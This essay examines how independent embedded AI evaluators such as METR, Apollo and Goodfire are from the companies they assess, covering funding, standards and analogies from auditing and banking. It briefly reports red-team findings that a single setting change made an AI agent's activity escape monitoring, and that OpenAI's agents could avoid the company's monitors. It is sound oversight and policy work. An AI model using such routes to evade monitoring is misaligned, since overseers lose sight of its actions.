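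Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first two conditions fairly well, but operational independence is difficult for anyone who needs the company's permission to work and uses its offices and computers.

An earlier visit shows why METR accepts this dependence. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with no ties to the company and no access would probably have missed it.

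Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Gyges points out that METR's staff know they could lose their place, and that about 35 people can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees. Gyges considers Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors badly misleading, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR was more modest about its role in the past, explaining in an older statement that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

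A company that can choose its evaluators can get lenient findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest evaluators using different methods would rate the danger of the same model at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. If the company knows their past work and invites the most lenient one, the public sees a 2 instead of the average of 5. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still select the outsiders who assess them, and proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding.

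The four ties could each soften a report in a different way, so they also need different remedies.

| Tie | Why an evaluator might soften a finding | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | It wants the company to renew the contract | Money from a pool that the company doesn't control |
| A donor's stake | It worries about its next grant | Many unconnected donors who disclose their shares |
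| Staff movement | Its staff want jobs at the company or trust their old colleagues | Waiting periods, and people stepping aside |
| Fear of losing access | The company may not invite it back | A legal right of access, or somebody else choosing the evaluator |

METR has dealt best with direct payment. It can do least about access, because the remedies depend on companies and governments.

### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

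METR's published work suggests that it isn't afraid to criticise AI companies. In May 2026, it reviewed the discussion of AI automating research in Anthropic's risk report and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

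Anthropic still invited METR in five months later, so at least one company did not punish a critical review by withdrawing access. METR has also criticised OpenAI. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several ways OpenAI's agents could avoid the company's monitoring. They also found that, when their tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error.

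These reports show that METR doesn't simply approve whatever the companies it evaluates do, but they can't show whether an evaluator without ties to those companies would have been harsher. Some criticism may even benefit both sides, since it makes the evaluator more credible and makes the company look open. A company could accept many reports of fixable flaws and still hope that nobody concludes it should stop training a model.

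*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who wants to prevent human extinction from AI, complains that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning extinction. METR's public description of itself does warn that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the harm could be enormous. The complaint is therefore partly about wording, which can matter when a government reads an evaluator's report.

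Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and used to make grants at Open Philanthropy, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of its difficult judgements. It would then be harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

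METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than redacting evidence without telling readers. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be read in several ways. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement in the kind of case where personal ties could affect it most.

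METR could test for this bias more directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who aren't embedded should regularly review their colleagues' findings. METR could give both groups the same evidence and ask each to rate the risk before they talk to each other. If the embedded staff consistently rated the risk lower, either closeness had biased them or they had learned something reassuring that wasn't in the evidence provided. A few such comparisons wouldn't settle the question, but they would be better evidence than a map of personal connections.

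### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given outsiders narrower access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, an AI evaluation non-profit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks all four are good choices. But he points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. The agreements cover "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, and the company decides which of those resources each evaluation needs.

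Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

A stricter rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens one of the main reasons for being inside a company, which is to hear what its documents leave out.

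METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities, but only within the run and access agreed with OpenAI. The two have also agreed in principle to a second project, which would test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR will therefore be working with two direct competitors, which makes it less dependent on either but gives each a reason to worry about what METR's staff might accidentally tell the other.

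Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has the most complicated position. It will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, OpenAI's main rival partly owns one of its assessors. An evaluator in this position might be too soft on a possible buyer or too hard on an investor's competitor, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which.

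### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have tried to address some of these problems by writing their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's staff contributed to the standard. The organisations that have to meet the standard therefore largely wrote it.

AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, either organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company. It must also complete a checklist that includes whether anyone working on the evaluation is currently employed by the company or a direct competitor.

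SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows AEF-1, has a policy that developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something because it is dangerous or protected intellectual property, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

The forum asked for more in September 2026, after several companies had promised to embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It sets five conditions:

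1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
2. Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
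4. Companies should not retaliate, for example by suing, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but it lacks the guarantee that METR won't lose its place. Accenture's arrangement appears to fail the first condition because Accenture does other business with Anthropic. OpenAI's terms do not meet the fifth. The letter is not binding, but journalists and regulators can compare the agreements with it.

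### The gaps that Bak-Coleman found

After Bak-Coleman published his map of the funding, people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He responded with a detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard ignores most of what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. He published it on 3 December, so the forum has had little time to answer.

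His best point is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company. An evaluator who left the company or finished a consulting job there last month, or who is waiting for a job offer, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman describes two cases. Someone who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "no". A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't show this connection.

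The job talks are the most serious conflict in the public record, although they don't show that the evaluator softened anything. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own report, which disclosed the talks even though the checklist hadn't specifically asked about them. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, which seems to cover job talks, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could still answer the checklist accurately and leave them out. Adding a question about the past few years and any current job talks would fix this.

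Disclosing a conflict of interest would warn the reader but not remove the conflict. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many people would if they knew that one of the assessors was hoping to join the company being assessed. It would be safer for that person to step aside, or for METR to have someone with no such plans redo their part of the work.

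Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it does require disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator. Medical guideline panels have a stricter rule. A member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 could adopt a similar rule. Goodfire's work for OpenAI would then depend on whether Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire.

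He adds that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators' donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. A modest rule would require any donor that provides more than, say, 5% of an evaluator's budget to name the AI companies it has invested in. The evaluator could publish this beside its list of donors. It could still accept the money, since refusing it could leave the evaluator with too little to do the work.

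Bak-Coleman's other major objection is that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access as a reward. He is right, but this isn't really a flaw in the drafting, because evaluators can't write a rule that makes a company invite them back.

### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives can change its findings comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

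The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The researchers changed several things for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A second team went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

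Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This modest improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator.

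Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the result can't simply be due to the new system having better auditors. Auditors' honesty depended heavily on who chose them, who paid them and whether anybody checked their work.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also concerned auditors whom the plants paid, so it is more relevant to Accenture than to METR. A smaller experiment suggests that money isn't the only problem. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe giving 139 professional auditors some ambiguous accounting cases. Those who had to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, although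 none of them risked losing a client over the answer. Imagining a role is much less realistic than auditing a factory, but the result suggests that people can favour their host without meaning to.

AI evaluation has only some of what Gujarat introduced.

| Change in Gujarat | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None. Companies choose their evaluators |
| Central payment | Partial. Donors pay for METR's work, but there is no common fund, and Anthropic pays Accenture |
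| Repeat checks by a second team | Rare. Several evaluators may study one company, but mostly different questions |
| Rewards for accuracy | None, apart from reputation |

AI has made more progress on access. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, published in January, found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked practices that are normal in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Embedded evaluators now have a good deal of such information. But this access doesn't protect their independence, because the companies decide who gets it.

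Repeat checks would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they might honestly disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this. But some findings are easier to check. If METR reports that an agent can avoid a monitor by changing a setting, a second team can change the setting and see whether the monitor fails. An AI regulator could start by randomly selecting a tenth of such findings, including some where the evaluator found no problem, and paying another team to repeat the tests.

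### Resident inspectors and bank supervisors

Other industries have had embedded inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and each inspector normally stays at one plant for no more than seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is continuously present at the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues also cite a federal law under which certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

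An evaluator's independence depends mainly on whether the company can cut off its funding and access, not on whether the funding came from the company. In the US, nuclear operators cover most of their regulator's budget, and banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. But the inspectors are federal employees, and a plant that dislikes its inspector can't refuse to pay or keep the inspector out.

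Bank supervision also offers an example of a company choosing its regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller's office to the Office of Thrift Supervision, another federal regulator, which had a reputation for being gentler. Countrywide nearly collapsed the following year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

Supervisors can grow too close to a bank even when they have legal powers over it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Staff told him in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential and that those working inside the banks could quickly start to see things as the banks did. This evidence is staff impressions rather than measurements, but the staff had seen it happen.

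A stronger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient mainly because they worried more about the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Staff movement between regulators and industry may therefore matter less than it appears to, at least where supervisors already have secure public jobs.

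The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would create a similar system for AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company couldn't choose the friendliest evaluators or dismiss them for an unwelcome report, and a regulator would have the power to act on what they found.

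Evaluators who worked for the government would depend on it instead of on AI companies. The White House has already asked companies to withhold models from Britain's institute, and staff at the American counterpart have reportedly begun reporting informally to the White House. An administration that wanted good news about American AI could appoint lenient evaluators or keep their reports secret. The government would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as METR and the companies, probably at lower salaries.

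Outside evaluators would therefore still be useful if the bill became law. METR and government evaluators could repeat some of each other's tests. Both would have ties, but METR would depend mostly on donors and companies, and government evaluators mostly on politicians, so they would be less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason.
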